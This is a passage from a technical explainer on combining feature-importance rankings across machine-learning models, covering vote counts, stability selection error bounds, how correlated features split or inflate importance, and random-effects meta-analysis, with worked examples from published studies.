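Distance is consistently third, while flow rate and voltage are nearly always either second or last. The mean ranks hide this difference, and the median ranks hide it completely, since all three medians are 3. Flow rate has a small lead over voltage, but one more model that ranked voltage second and flow rate last would leave them tied.

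The counts also limit how the models can have ordered all three features. Distance ranks third in 15 models, between flow rate and voltage. Seven to nine of these models put flow rate above distance and voltage below it, and the other six to eight do the reverse. The published means and standard deviations allow three combinations of orders across the models. In one combination, the majority comparisons form a cycle, with voltage beating flow rate by 11 models to 10, flow rate beating distance by 13 to 8, and distance beating voltage by 11 to 10. In the other two, the majority comparisons give the same order as the mean ranks.

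### Agreement at chance level

Mahdian and colleagues also measured how similar the models' rankings were. Across all pairs of models, the top-3 lists had a mean overlap of 0.778, and the mean Spearman rank correlation was 0.584, which they describe as moderate overall agreement. Both figures are about what one would expect if every model ranked concentration first and the other three features in random order.

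With four features, a top-3 list leaves out only the last one. Two models with the same feature in last place share all three top features, and any other two models share two of the three. In the table, 70 of the 210 pairs of models have the same last feature, so the mean overlap is (70 × 1 + 140 × 2/3) / 210 = 0.778. If the features were ordered randomly, two models would have the same last feature a third of the time, so the expected overlap would also be 0.778.

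For four features, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the summed squared rank differences. Concentration adds nothing to this sum when every model ranks it first. If the other three features are in random order, they add 4 on average, so the expected correlation is 0.600. The reported mean of 0.584 is slightly lower and close to 0.580, the lowest mean possible for 21 models that all rank concentration first.

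Individual rankings can be non-random even when their average agreement is at chance level. Distance ranked third in 15 models, whereas random orders would put it third in about seven. The average agreement is low because many pairs of models have opposite orders, which offset the pairs that agree. The models may disagree partly because they use different types of algorithm, as the correlations were higher among the tree-based models. Differences in accuracy may also contribute, since the tree ensembles predicted best and the neural networks were less accurate and less stable.

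The study's main conclusion, that concentration is the only fully robust feature, stands. All 21 models rank it first, and it has a known physical role in determining the solution's viscosity. The distinctions among the other features are less secure. Mahdian and colleagues call voltage and distance moderately reliable and only flow rate variable, but voltage has a slightly larger standard deviation than flow rate and ranks third in just as few models.

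## What does a count of top-feature votes measure?

A vote count uses even less of each ranking than an average rank does. The analyst picks a cutoff k, and a feature gets one vote from every model that ranks it among its k most important features:

top-k votes of j = Σₘ [ rⱼₘ ≤ k ]

The bracket is 1 if the feature's rank in model m is k or better, and 0 otherwise. With k = 1, the formula counts the models that rank the feature first. Dividing the count by the number of models M gives the feature's vote share. If no features tie, each model contributes k votes, so the counts of all the features add up to kM.

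There is a simple link to the mean rank. Adding up a feature's votes for every k from 1 to p − 1, where p is the number of features, gives its Borda count. A vote count therefore keeps one cutoff and discards the others, and the choice of cutoff can change the order. The 21 electrospinning models show this clearly:

| Feature | Votes with k = 1 | Votes with k = 2 | Votes with k = 3 | Sum (Borda count) |
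|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 21 | 21 | 21 | 63 |
| Flow rate | 0 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Voltage | 0 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Distance | 0 | 2 | 17 | 19 |

Distance comes last with k = 2 and second with k = 3, because 15 of the models rank it third.

### The frequency count in WISFC

*Synthesizing Explainability Across Multiple ML Models for Structured Data* (Veledar, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a vote count with an average. Its framework, WISFC (Weighted Importance Score and Frequency Count), gives every feature two numbers. The weighted importance score is the feature's average rank or average rescaled score, optionally weighted toward the more accurate models. The frequency count is the number of top-k votes the feature receives, for example with k = 10. An analyst might then keep features with at least half of the votes and an average in the top quarter.

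Veledar and colleagues also suggest multiplying the average by the vote share. This makes sense only if a higher average is better. With average ranks, lower is better, so a feature with an average rank of 5 and one vote out of five would score 1 and place ahead of a feature with an average rank of 2 and all five votes, which would score 2.

The paper illustrates average rank and top-3 share with an example of five models. Blood pressure has ranks 1, 2, 4, 1 and 3, an average of 2.2, and cholesterol has ranks 1, 8, 2, 15 and 1, an average of 5.4. The paper gives their top-3 shares as 100% and 80%, but the listed ranks give 80% and 60%. The two features differ by only one vote, although one model ranks cholesterol 15th.

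The WISFC case study used a few hundred patients, 20 candidate features and five types of model. Age and blood pressure were the only features in every model's top five. Keeping only these two would have excluded glucose and body mass index, both known risk factors. WISFC kept them, with four votes out of five each and average ranks of 2.2 and 4.0. A genetic marker that only the support vector machine ranked highly got one vote.

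Veledar and colleagues report that this ranking was far more stable under resampling than the top five of the most accurate model, but they give no figures. The published averages also look approximate. Age has an average rank of 1.4, but it was outside the top three in one of the five models, so its average could not have been better than 1.6. The case shows that a vote count is less strict than requiring every model to agree. It is still unknown whether WISFC finds the right features more often than a plain average does, and Veledar and colleagues say a systematic benchmark is needed.

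### Vote strength in the antibiotic study

In *A consensus-weighted multi-agent ensemble feature selection framework for antibiotic susceptibility prediction*, Madhalaimuthu and Radhakrishnan (2026) made the vote count part of a single score. They wanted to predict whether an antibiotic would work against bacteria found in children with respiratory infections. Their data had 3,663 test results and 64 features.

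Six methods ranked the features. Two were the built-in importance scores of a random forest and of boosted trees. Another two were statistical measures of the link between a feature and the outcome, the ANOVA F-test and mutual information. The last two used the same two tree algorithms again, but repeatedly retrained the model and dropped the weakest feature. The vote strength V of a feature is the number of top-20 lists that contain it, divided by six. The final score is

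S = 0.60 C + 0.30 V − 0.10 Λ

where C is the average of the feature's six min-max scaled scores and Λ is a penalty for a strong association (above 0.80) with another feature. The 20 features with the highest S went into the prediction models.

The vote term makes S drop abruptly when a feature falls out of a list's top 20. If a feature slips from 20th to 21st place in one list, V falls by 1/6, which lowers S by 0.05. The feature's scaled score in that list would have to fall by 0.5, half the distance between the best feature and the worst, to lower S by the same amount through C.

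A cutoff of 20 out of 64 is also generous. If six independent methods ordered the features at random, each feature would have a 31% chance of entering any one list. On average, about 18 of the 64 features would get three or more votes, and 0.06 would get all six. Full vote strength is therefore informative, but a vote strength of 0.5 (three votes) means little. Even this comparison overstates the evidence from agreement, because the methods are not independent. Four of the six rely on just two algorithms, and all six used the same training data.

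Madhalaimuthu and Radhakrishnan describe the 20 features as a practical limit fixed in advance, not an optimum. They repeated the whole selection on 20 random resamples of the training data. Of the 20 features chosen from the full training data, 13 were chosen again in every resample, and the less stable ones were mostly near the bottom of the list.

### Choosing k

When k is small, features with nearly equal importance can get very different vote counts. Suppose that in each of 30 models, one feature has 25.1% of the total importance and another has 24.9%. With k = 1, the first gets 30 votes and the second gets none. If the lead instead changes with the random seed, they may get 15 votes each, although the scores have barely changed.

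An analyst can test whether a model's top features are clearly separated from the rest. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a test for importance scores that are averages over random samples, such as sampled SHAP values or LOCO. It compares each feature in the top k with every feature outside it, and accounts for the top features having been selected for their high observed scores. The top-k set passes only if every comparison is significant. A related test checks the order within the set. Both tests account for sampling noise in a single model's scores, so a feature can pass in one model and still rank low in another.

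When k is large, so many features make each model's top k that the vote count no longer separates the best features from the merely adequate ones. At k = p, every feature has M votes. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes an extreme case in which all the rankings have the same 600 top features but in completely different orders. A stability index based only on which features are in the list still gives this case a perfect score of 1.

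Veledar and colleagues advise setting k near the number of features the analyst expects to matter, then trying several values. A robust feature should keep a high count across a reasonable range of k.

Another option is to let the lists vary in length and give each feature on a longer list less weight. Zobolas, George and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Prognostic Biomarker Discovery in Pancreatic Cancer Through Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection*, did this with nine types of survival model and 100 random subsamples of the patients. Each combination of model and subsample produced one list, and the features on a list split one vote equally, so each feature on a list of five got a fifth of a vote. Lists from models that predicted better on held-out patients counted for more. In three groups of 71 to 125 patients, the method selected fewer and more stable features than a single lasso-type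 model, with comparable accuracy. The two methods differed in several other ways, so the voting rule may not explain these results.

### When 133 features have full support

*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) shows what happens when the threshold for a vote is very low. Wang and Barr looked for features that predict how readable people find a piece of code, using 1,100 rated samples and 228 candidate features, such as the length of the longest line. Some features required a language model to measure how predictable the code was, and others required an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Combining three language models with five embedding models gave 15 versions of the data and a feature ranking for each.

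For each version, they fitted a lasso-type logistic regression to 200 random subsamples. A feature had support in that version if it received a nonzero coefficient in at least one of the 200 fits, or in a fit to all the samples. This criterion is even looser than a top-k vote with a large k, and 133 of the 228 features had support in all 15 versions.

Wang and Barr sorted the features by support and broke ties first by how often the 200 fits selected the feature, averaged over the 15 versions. The remaining tie-breakers were, in order, the average size of its coefficient, the average of one divided by its rank, its best rank in any version, and its name. Their final model uses the top 11 features, which all came from the 133 that shared the maximum support. The vote count therefore only moved the other 95 features below this group and did not affect the order of the 11.

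A count of 15 out of 15 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for some features the 15 votes were far from independent. Of the 228 features, 82 were traditional measurements, such as line length, that need neither type of model and had identical values in all 15 versions.

### A winner with seven first places out of 30

Top-1 votes have the opposite problem when the models' first places are split among several features. In this constructed example, 30 classifiers rank 12 features. Features A1, A2 and A3 are near-duplicates, such as three measurements of the same substance in a patient's blood.

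| Feature | First places | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 23.3% |
| A1, A2, A3 | 4 each | 13.3% each |
| C, D, E | 2 each | 6.7% each |
| F, G, H, I, J | 1 each | 3.3% each |

B wins the vote, but 23 of the 30 models rank something else first, and the count doesn't show where those models rank B. If they all put it second, its mean rank is 1.77 and it is a good consensus choice. If they all put it last, its mean rank is 9.43, and every other feature ranks above B in those 23 models. Counting top-3 votes would distinguish the two cases, because B would have 30 in the first and 7 in the second, compared with an average of 7.5 per feature.

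Features in the A group came first in 12 models. Those first places are split among the group's near-duplicates because each can stand in for the others, and different models use different ones. As an underlying quantity, A comes first most often, by 12 models to B's 7. Neither has a majority, so it would be inaccurate to say that the models agree on B just because it came first in 7 of 30.

The grouping needs a justification that doesn't depend on the votes, such as high correlation between the features. Otherwise an analyst could group C to J, which are unrelated but have 11 first places in total, and rank the group above B.

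A single number can describe how fragmented the first places are. If sⱼ is the share of first places that feature j receives, the effective number of top features is

N = 1 / Σⱼ sⱼ²

Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. If n features have equal shares of the first places, N is n, and if one feature ranks first in every model, N is 1. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two models drawn at random with replacement have the same top feature.

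In the example, the squared counts add up to 49 + 3 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 114, so N is 900 / 114 = 7.9 and the probability of a match is 12.7%. Merging the A group raises the sum to 49 + 144 + 12 + 5 = 210, which lowers N to 4.3 and raises the probability of a match to 23.3%. Counting one quantity under three names therefore caused nearly half of the apparent fragmentation.

N is 1 in the electrospinning study and 2.7 for the four credit models. N can't exceed the number of models, so values from four models and from 30 are not directly comparable. It also doesn't show whether each model's top feature ranked first by a wide or narrow margin.

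### Stability selection

The vote counts described so far come with no error rate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, obtained one by taking the votes from random halves of the data instead of from different algorithms. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw half of the cases at random.
2. Run a selection algorithm, such as the lasso, on this half and record which features it selects.
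3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature that the algorithm selected in at least a share t of the runs.

Let q be the average number of features selected per run. If t is above one half, and under assumptions described below, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2t − 1) p)

With p = 1,000 features, q = 20 and t = 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. On average, at most one irrelevant feature is selected in every two analyses. Lowering t to 0.6 raises the limit to 2.

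The formula follows from treating the halves as pairs that split the data between them. A feature selected in a fraction t = 90% of the halves must be selected in both halves of at least 2t − 1 = 80% of the pairs. An irrelevant feature has at most a q / p = 2% chance of selection in one half. The two halves share no cases, so its chance of selection in both is at most 0.02² = 0.0004. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this happens in at least 80% of the pairs is at most 0.0004 / 0.8 = 0.0005. Multiplying by 1,000 features gives the bound of 0.5.

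Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 115 samples and the activity of 4,088 genes. They scrambled the values of all but six genes, so only those six could carry information about the outcome. An ordinary lasso, tuned for prediction, included 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unscrambled. When they also varied the lasso's penalty at random from gene to gene, all six unscrambled genes came ahead of every scrambled one.

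The bound rests on three main assumptions. The cases must be independent draws from the same population, the algorithm must do no worse than random guessing, and the selections of irrelevant features must be exchangeable, which means that swapping any two of these features would leave the probabilities unchanged. Exchangeability can fail if some irrelevant features are correlated with a useful one and others are not. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but reports that the bound was quite reliable in experiments with the lasso.

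*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removed the need for exchangeability by drawing the halves in complementary pairs. Its guarantee is weaker, because it limits the number of rarely selected features that get through, rather than the number of irrelevant features. If the algorithm selects 50 of 1,000 features per run and t is 0.6, then on average at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probability get through as in a single run. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) extends this result to a method designed to exclude irrelevant features that are correlated with useful ones.

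The method can still miss useful features even when it limits false selections. In a simulation in *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022), ten near-copies of an important hidden variable were each selected in a smaller share of runs than many features with weaker effects. To fix this, Faletto and Bien count the runs that select at least one of the copies. The same rule applies to top-k votes with k above 1, where adding up the copies' votes could count a model twice.

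### Why the bound does not cover a hand-picked set of classifiers

The formula usually does not apply to vote shares from 30 classifiers, mainly because the classifiers tend to learn from the same cases. The factor (q / p)² requires two halves with no cases in common, so that a chance pattern in one is unlikely to recur in the other. A chance pattern in a shared dataset can affect every classifier's votes. In the extreme case, all 30 select the same 20 irrelevant features out of 1,000. All 20 then have full support (t = 1), while the formula gives an average of at most 0.4 such features.

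The vote share also has no fixed meaning when the analyst picks the models. In stability selection, it estimates the probability that one algorithm selects a feature when run on a random half of the data. With hand-picked classifiers, adding five more tree ensembles would raise the vote share of features that tree ensembles tend to rank highly. Different algorithms may also tend to select different irrelevant features, which makes the exchangeability assumption harder to defend.

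Even if the assumptions held, the formula would often give a weak limit or none. In the antibiotic study, q is 20 and p is 64, so the limit for features on all six lists would be 400 / 64 = 6.25 false selections. B in the constructed example would have no limit, because its vote share of 23% is below one half. An analyst who wants an error bound can run stability selection separately for each algorithm and then compare the resulting lists. Each list has its own bound, but the bounds don't apply to the number of algorithms that agree.

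## Why do correlated features split the votes and shrink the averages?

When several features carry the same information, a model can spread its weight over them or rely on only one. Either way, each feature can look less important than the information it carries. This is why the near-duplicates in the 30-classifier example split their first places, and why average scores can shrink.

### The arithmetic of identical copies

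Suppose an outcome follows y = βz + noise, and a dataset contains m identical copies of z, each with a variance of 1. A linear model gives the copies weights w₁ to wₘ. Its predictions depend only on the sum of these weights, so all models whose weights add up to β are equally accurate. If a model spreads its weight evenly, each copy has the weight β/m and the following scores:

mean absolute SHAP value of one copy = (|β| / m) · mean of |z − average of z|

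permutation importance of one copy = 2β² / m²

LOCO of one copy = 0

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average, so it shrinks in proportion to the weight. Shuffling one copy changes each prediction by the copy's weight, β/m, times the difference between two randomly drawn values. That difference has a variance of 2, so shuffling adds 2(β/m)² to the mean squared error. The LOCO importance is zero because the retrained model shifts the missing weight to the remaining copies. With two copies, each one keeps half of the SHAP importance, a quarter of the permutation importance and none of the LOCO importance.

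In the next table, a signal with a weight of 1.0 appears as three copies, and an unrelated feature has a weight of 0.4. The SHAP column leaves out each feature's mean distance from its average, which is the same for all features here.

| Feature | SHAP | Permutation importance | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, if it had only one copy | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Each of the three copies | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |
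| Unrelated feature | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The unrelated feature outranks every copy under all three scores, even though removing it would raise the squared error by only 0.16, compared with 1.00 for removing all three copies.

This happens even when features are not exact copies. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that in a linear model, a feature's LOCO is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and at 0.99 it is 2%. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, tested two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a time credited the pair with only about half of its joint value.

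A LOCO of zero is still correct as a measure of what an analyst loses by dropping one copy. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes marginal importance from conditional importance. Marginal importance compares a model that uses only the feature with one that uses no features, while conditional importance is what the feature adds to all the others. An exact copy has the signal's full marginal importance but no conditional importance.

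### Spreading the weight or picking one copy

Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty equal to the sum of its squared weights. Three copies of a feature with weights of 1/3 each give a penalty of 1/3, while a single copy with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, so ridge regression spreads the weight across the copies. The lasso's penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. Small chance differences between near-copies then determine the weights, and the lasso tends to pick one copy. Faletto and Bien proved this for a dataset with two near-copies of a strong signal and one weaker feature. In large samples, the first two features to enter the lasso are almost always one of the copies and the weaker feature. Each copy therefore gets a top-2 vote from about half of the models, while the weaker feature gets one from nearly all of them.

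A single tree also picks one feature from a group of copies, because each split uses one feature and splitting again on a copy at the same point would achieve nothing. A random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so different trees use different copies and the forest spreads importance across them.

If chance decides which copy each model picks, spreading and picking give the same average SHAP importance:

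| Model | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model that spreads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| First model that picks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Second model that picks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Third model that picks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Average of the models that pick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

An analyst cannot distinguish the two cases using only the averages. The standard deviation of a copy's score across models does distinguish them. It is 0 when each model spreads the importance across the copies and 0.47 when each model picks one. A large standard deviation could also mean that the models rely on different information, but then the total for the three copies would vary too, and here that total is 1.00 in every model.

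Other consensus rules give different results in the two cases. With top-1 votes, the unrelated feature wins every vote among models that spread weight across the copies, but none among models that pick one copy, where it always ranks second. Average permutation importance also changes because it depends on squared weights. Each copy averages 0.22 when the models spread the weight and 0.67 when they pick one copy, while the unrelated feature averages 0.32 in both cases. Replacing ridge regressions with lassos could therefore move the unrelated feature from first place to last without changing any predictions.

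*Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification* (Sadeghi and Karami, 2026) ranked 25 features for telling galaxies, quasars and stars apart. Three of them were an object's apparent radius, its logarithm and (almost exactly) its reciprocal, which are interchangeable for a tree. Over 30 resamples of the data, the logarithm had a mean SHAP rank of 12.2 in a boosted-tree model, with a standard deviation of 8.7. Its rank from three other methods was 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Two of those methods score each feature on its own, so copies do not split the credit. The combined ranking averaged all four methods and put the three versions of the radius second, fourth and seventh, which shows that copies can take several of the top places as well as drop out of a list.

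The other dataset is *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a water-quality monitoring benchmark that contained 20 altered copies of its columns. Some copies were multiplied by a random factor, and others had noise added. Recalculating the SHAP values another way changed the order within groups made up of a column and its copies, but not the order of the groups. A forest trained without the copies still had an accuracy of 0.9904.

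### When correlation raises importance

Correlation can also raise importance scores. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated 500 datasets with 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were uncorrelated and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Because the first two sets had coefficients of the same sizes, their permutation importance in a random forest should have been about the same, but it was far too high for the correlated features.

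One reason is that a tree's first split is selected by evaluating each feature on its own. The fourth feature has no effect of its own, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, compared with only −5 for the fifth feature, which has a coefficient of −5. When several candidate features were available, the trees split first on the fourth feature more often than on the fifth. Shuffling a feature adds to the problem because it also breaks that feature's link with the other correlated features.

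This result is compatible with the example of the three copies, which share one fixed signal, so each gets part of it. But in the simulation of Strobl and colleagues, three of the correlated features add effects of their own, and a tree can use any of the four as a stand-in for the total. Toloşi and Lengauer described the shrinking case in 2011 for random forests, lasso-type models and support vector machines. In their simulations, the scores of correlated features fell as their group grew, so an important group could rank low.

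Averaging over more models does not necessarily rank the right features first. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) averaged impurity decreases over 1,000 simulated runs. The features that affected the outcome ranked first when all features were independent or equally correlated, but noise features ranked first when the correlations were uneven.

Some Shapley-based scores share credit with features that add nothing to the others. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which x₁ drives x₂, x₂ drives x₃, and only x₃ drives the outcome. The score of a feature is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could enter a model. This gives 0.33 to x₁, 0.83 to x₂ and 1.83 to x₃. The first two together get 39% of the total, although neither adds anything once x₃ is known. (The SHAP values of a fitted linear model that uses only x₃ would be zero for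 both.)

Whether the higher scores are a flaw depends on the use. A later simulation study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, notes that they can help in genetics, where several correlated markers with high scores may point to the region that contains the relevant variant.

### The breast cancer gene lists

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity predicted whether a breast tumour would spread within five years. Other teams published their own lists, which had very few genes in common. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17.

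Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, tested whether different patients and laboratory methods were the only reason studies selected different genes. They applied a single method to van 't Veer's data, which had 96 patients and 5,852 genes after filtering. They ranked the genes by their correlation with the outcome in 77 patients, built a classifier from the top 70 and tested it on the other 19 patients. They then repeated this with each successive set of 70 genes. Seven lower-ranked sets predicted as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated the analysis with 1,000 random divisions of the patients, at least one lower-ranked set matched the top 70 in more than 70% of them.

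The top 70 genes depended heavily on which patients were sampled. Any two groups of 77 shared at least 58 patients, but their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew the patients with replacement, to imitate independent samples more closely, the average fell to 12.2. The lists varied this much because 1,234 genes were related to the outcome, many of them about equally strongly. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, with a sampling error of about 0.1.

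This instability has a different source from the shrinkage in a linear model, because Ein-Dor and colleagues scored each gene on its own and no model divided credit among the genes. A test group of 19 patients is also too small to reveal modest differences in accuracy. But the study shows that a feature can be missing from most top-k lists and still be about as useful as the features on them. Ein-Dor and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with many versions of every arbitrary choice, such as how the patients are divided, and studying how the results vary.

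Later work found that gene lists agree more when compared by groups of genes than by single genes. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared the 70-gene list with a list from research on wound healing. The lists shared only two genes, but both lists were linked to 142 of the same gene sets from the cancer literature, far more than chance would explain.

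But equal predictive success does not show that the lists reflect the same specific mechanism. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published lists with random sets of the same size. Eleven of the published lists had a weaker link with the outcome than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger link than 95% of the random sets. So many genes are related to the outcome that almost any large enough selection will predict it to some degree.

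### Dropping, merging and scoring together

The simplest remedy is to keep one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest before training. The remaining feature then gets all of the group's credit, but dropping features that are not exact copies loses information. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) removed the lower-ranked feature of each highly correlated pair among its top 25, but never removed a top-ten feature because doing so often made the model worse. Dropping the lower-ranked feature also relies on a ranking that the correlations may already have distorted.

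An analyst can instead merge each group of correlated features into one, for example by standardising and averaging them. If the features are noisy measurements of the same quantity, their average can predict better than any one of them because their errors partly cancel. However, the importance scores then describe a new model, so they cannot explain a deployed model that uses the original features.

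A group of features can be scored as a whole without changing the model. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles all the features in the group together, so that each case gets all its values for the group from one other case. Three copies with a total weight of 1.0 then have a joint importance of 2.00, however the model divides the weight among them. Adding up the separate scores does not work, because three equally weighted copies would score only about 0.22 each, or 0.67 in total.

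With SHAP, the analyst should add the signed values of the correlated features for each case before taking the absolute value. Two copies of a feature with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 have a joint effect of 1.0, but adding their absolute values gives 2.0. For LOCO, the analyst removes the whole group and retrains the model. A joint score does not show which member of the group the model relies on, so the analyst should report the individual scores as well.

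Some methods keep the features separate and correct each score for correlation. Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the features it correlates with. In their simulation, this gave almost equal scores to the correlated and uncorrelated features with coefficients of 5 and −5. The weaker correlated features still scored too high, but by much less. In data on 310 protein fragments, the method moved one property from 11th to 7th place among 104. It would not help with exact copies, because a feature's values hardly vary among cases with similar values of its copy.

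Verdinelli and Wasserman considered a version of LOCO that estimates what a feature's score would be if it were independent of the others. In a linear model, this gives the feature's squared coefficient. But the calculation uses predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in the data, where the model may be badly wrong. They call such corrections a "Faustian bargain" because removing the effect of correlation introduces other errors.

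### Cluster stability selection

The version of stability selection that Faletto and Bien designed for groups has five steps:

1. Divide the features into clusters, using prior knowledge or a clustering algorithm.
2. Draw pairs of random halves of the data that share no cases, and run the lasso on each half.
3. For each cluster, calculate the share of runs that selected at least one of its members.
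4. Keep the clusters with the highest shares, or all those above a threshold.
5. Replace each of these clusters with a weighted average of its members and fit the final model to these averages.

The weights can be equal or proportional to how often the lasso selected each member. A third option puts all the weight on the most frequently selected member, which gives a shorter list of features but usually worse predictions.

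In Faletto and Bien's simulation, each of the 1,000 datasets had ten near-copies of a hidden variable, ten other features with weaker effects and 80 noise features. Ordinary stability selection selected the most stable feature lists at most model sizes, largely because it consistently left out the near-copies. At most sizes it predicted worse than a single lasso. Cluster stability selection predicted better than both, and averaging the near-copies improved its predictions further. When some near-copies were much noisier than others, weighting them by how often the lasso selected them worked best.

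In these simulations the method received the correct clusters, which an analyst rarely has, so Faletto and Bien also tested it on real data by predicting the flowering time of 1,058 samples of thale cress from 1,000 genetic markers. Although they had to estimate the clusters, the version with frequency weights still gave the best predictions over 100 random divisions of the data. However, the method produces a list of clusters, so a biologist who wants to know which marker matters would need further experiments.

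### The choice of groups

The main objection to all of these group-based methods is that someone has to decide what counts as a group, and that decision can change the ranking. In *Comparing Feature Ranking Methods*, a tutorial in the documentation of the Python library scikit-explain, the software clusters the features automatically, but the user sets the number of clusters to ten. A different number could give different groups and a different ranking.

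Grouping unrelated features can inflate joint scores just as it inflates vote counts. Seven unrelated features with weights of 0.4 each have a joint permutation importance of 7 × 0.32 = 2.24, which is more than the 2.00 of the three copies.

Requiring a high correlation within each group prevents this, but the analyst must still choose a cutoff and a clustering rule. For the plant data, Faletto and Bien used single linkage, which joins two clusters as soon as one feature from each is similar enough, with a correlation cutoff of 0.5. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C, this rule puts all three in one cluster, even though A and C may be uncorrelated. A rule that requires every pair in a cluster to be similar would group only two of them.

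Suppose that in 11 models, D ranks first five times and A, B and C rank first twice each. D wins if A, B and C are counted separately. It still wins, by five votes to four, if only A and B are grouped, but it loses by six votes to five if all three are grouped. The clustering rules that produce these two groupings use only the correlations, so neither is an attempt to favour a particular feature.

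The error limits of cluster stability selection can't show which features belong together, because they hold for any division into clusters, even a meaningless one. Knowledge of the subject sometimes can, for example when several columns are measurements of the same substance. Otherwise, the analyst can choose the grouping rule before calculating any importance scores, then repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser cutoff. In the example with 11 models, the winner would depend on the cutoff, so neither D nor the group would be a reliable first choice.

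## What if each classifier was trained on different data?

In most of the examples so far, the models in each consensus learned from the same dataset, so their disagreement reflected uncertainty. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives a typical case, an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. One model ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors, while some others ranked them at the bottom. All the models describe the same population, in which blood pressure has only one true importance, so the spread of ranks shows how poorly a single model determines it.

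An analyst can also train one model per hospital, country or type of text. If the rankings then differ, the features may really matter more in some places than in others. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) trained separate classifiers to tell AI-generated from human text in five domains. Scrambling lexical density, the share of content words in a text, lowered accuracy by 32 points on answers from Reddit and 20 points on how-to articles, but by at most one point on scientific abstracts, stories and Wikipedia articles. The average drop, about 11 points, is far from the figure for any of the five domains. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the differences between domains.

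### One effect or a distribution of effects

Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies, involves the same choice. A common-effect model assumes that all studies measure one true effect and differ only by chance. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary:

yᵢ = θᵢ + sampling error with variance σᵢ²

θᵢ = a draw from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ²

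For feature importance, yᵢ is the score estimated from dataset i, and θᵢ is the score that unlimited data from the same source would give. If τ² is zero, the estimated scores differ only by chance, and a pooled estimate is the best summary. If τ² is large, μ is an average of underlying scores that differ substantially between sources.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrated the problem with two sets of studies. One contained eight real trials with no detectable heterogeneity (variation in the true effect), and the other contained 80 invented studies with widely varying effects. Both sets had the same estimated mean and standard error. Higgins and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the amount of heterogeneity and a prediction for a new study as well as the mean.

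The prediction usually takes the form of an interval:

95% prediction interval = μ̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from the t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus one. A confidence interval for the mean leaves out τ̂², so it keeps shrinking as studies are added, while the prediction interval does not shrink below the real spread.

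*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of 22 studies of exercise programmes for heart failure. Quality of life improved by 7.39 points on average, with a confidence interval from 4.47 to 10.30. The prediction interval runs from an improvement of 19.95 points to a worsening of 5.18. Siemens and colleagues calculate that about 65% of comparable studies would have a true benefit of at least five points.

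The average can even hide effects in opposite directions. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents that repair software. Each combination of a language model and a framework, which supplies the model's tools and workflow, was treated as one study. For each combination, the researchers calculated a correlation that is positive if successful runs have lower error rates. The weighted mean over 119 combinations was +0.006, but 47 of the correlations were positive, 48 were negative and the rest were near zero.

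An even split like this could also arise by chance if error rate had no link with success anywhere. To check, Ma and colleagues used the statistic

I² = 1 − (K − 1) / Q

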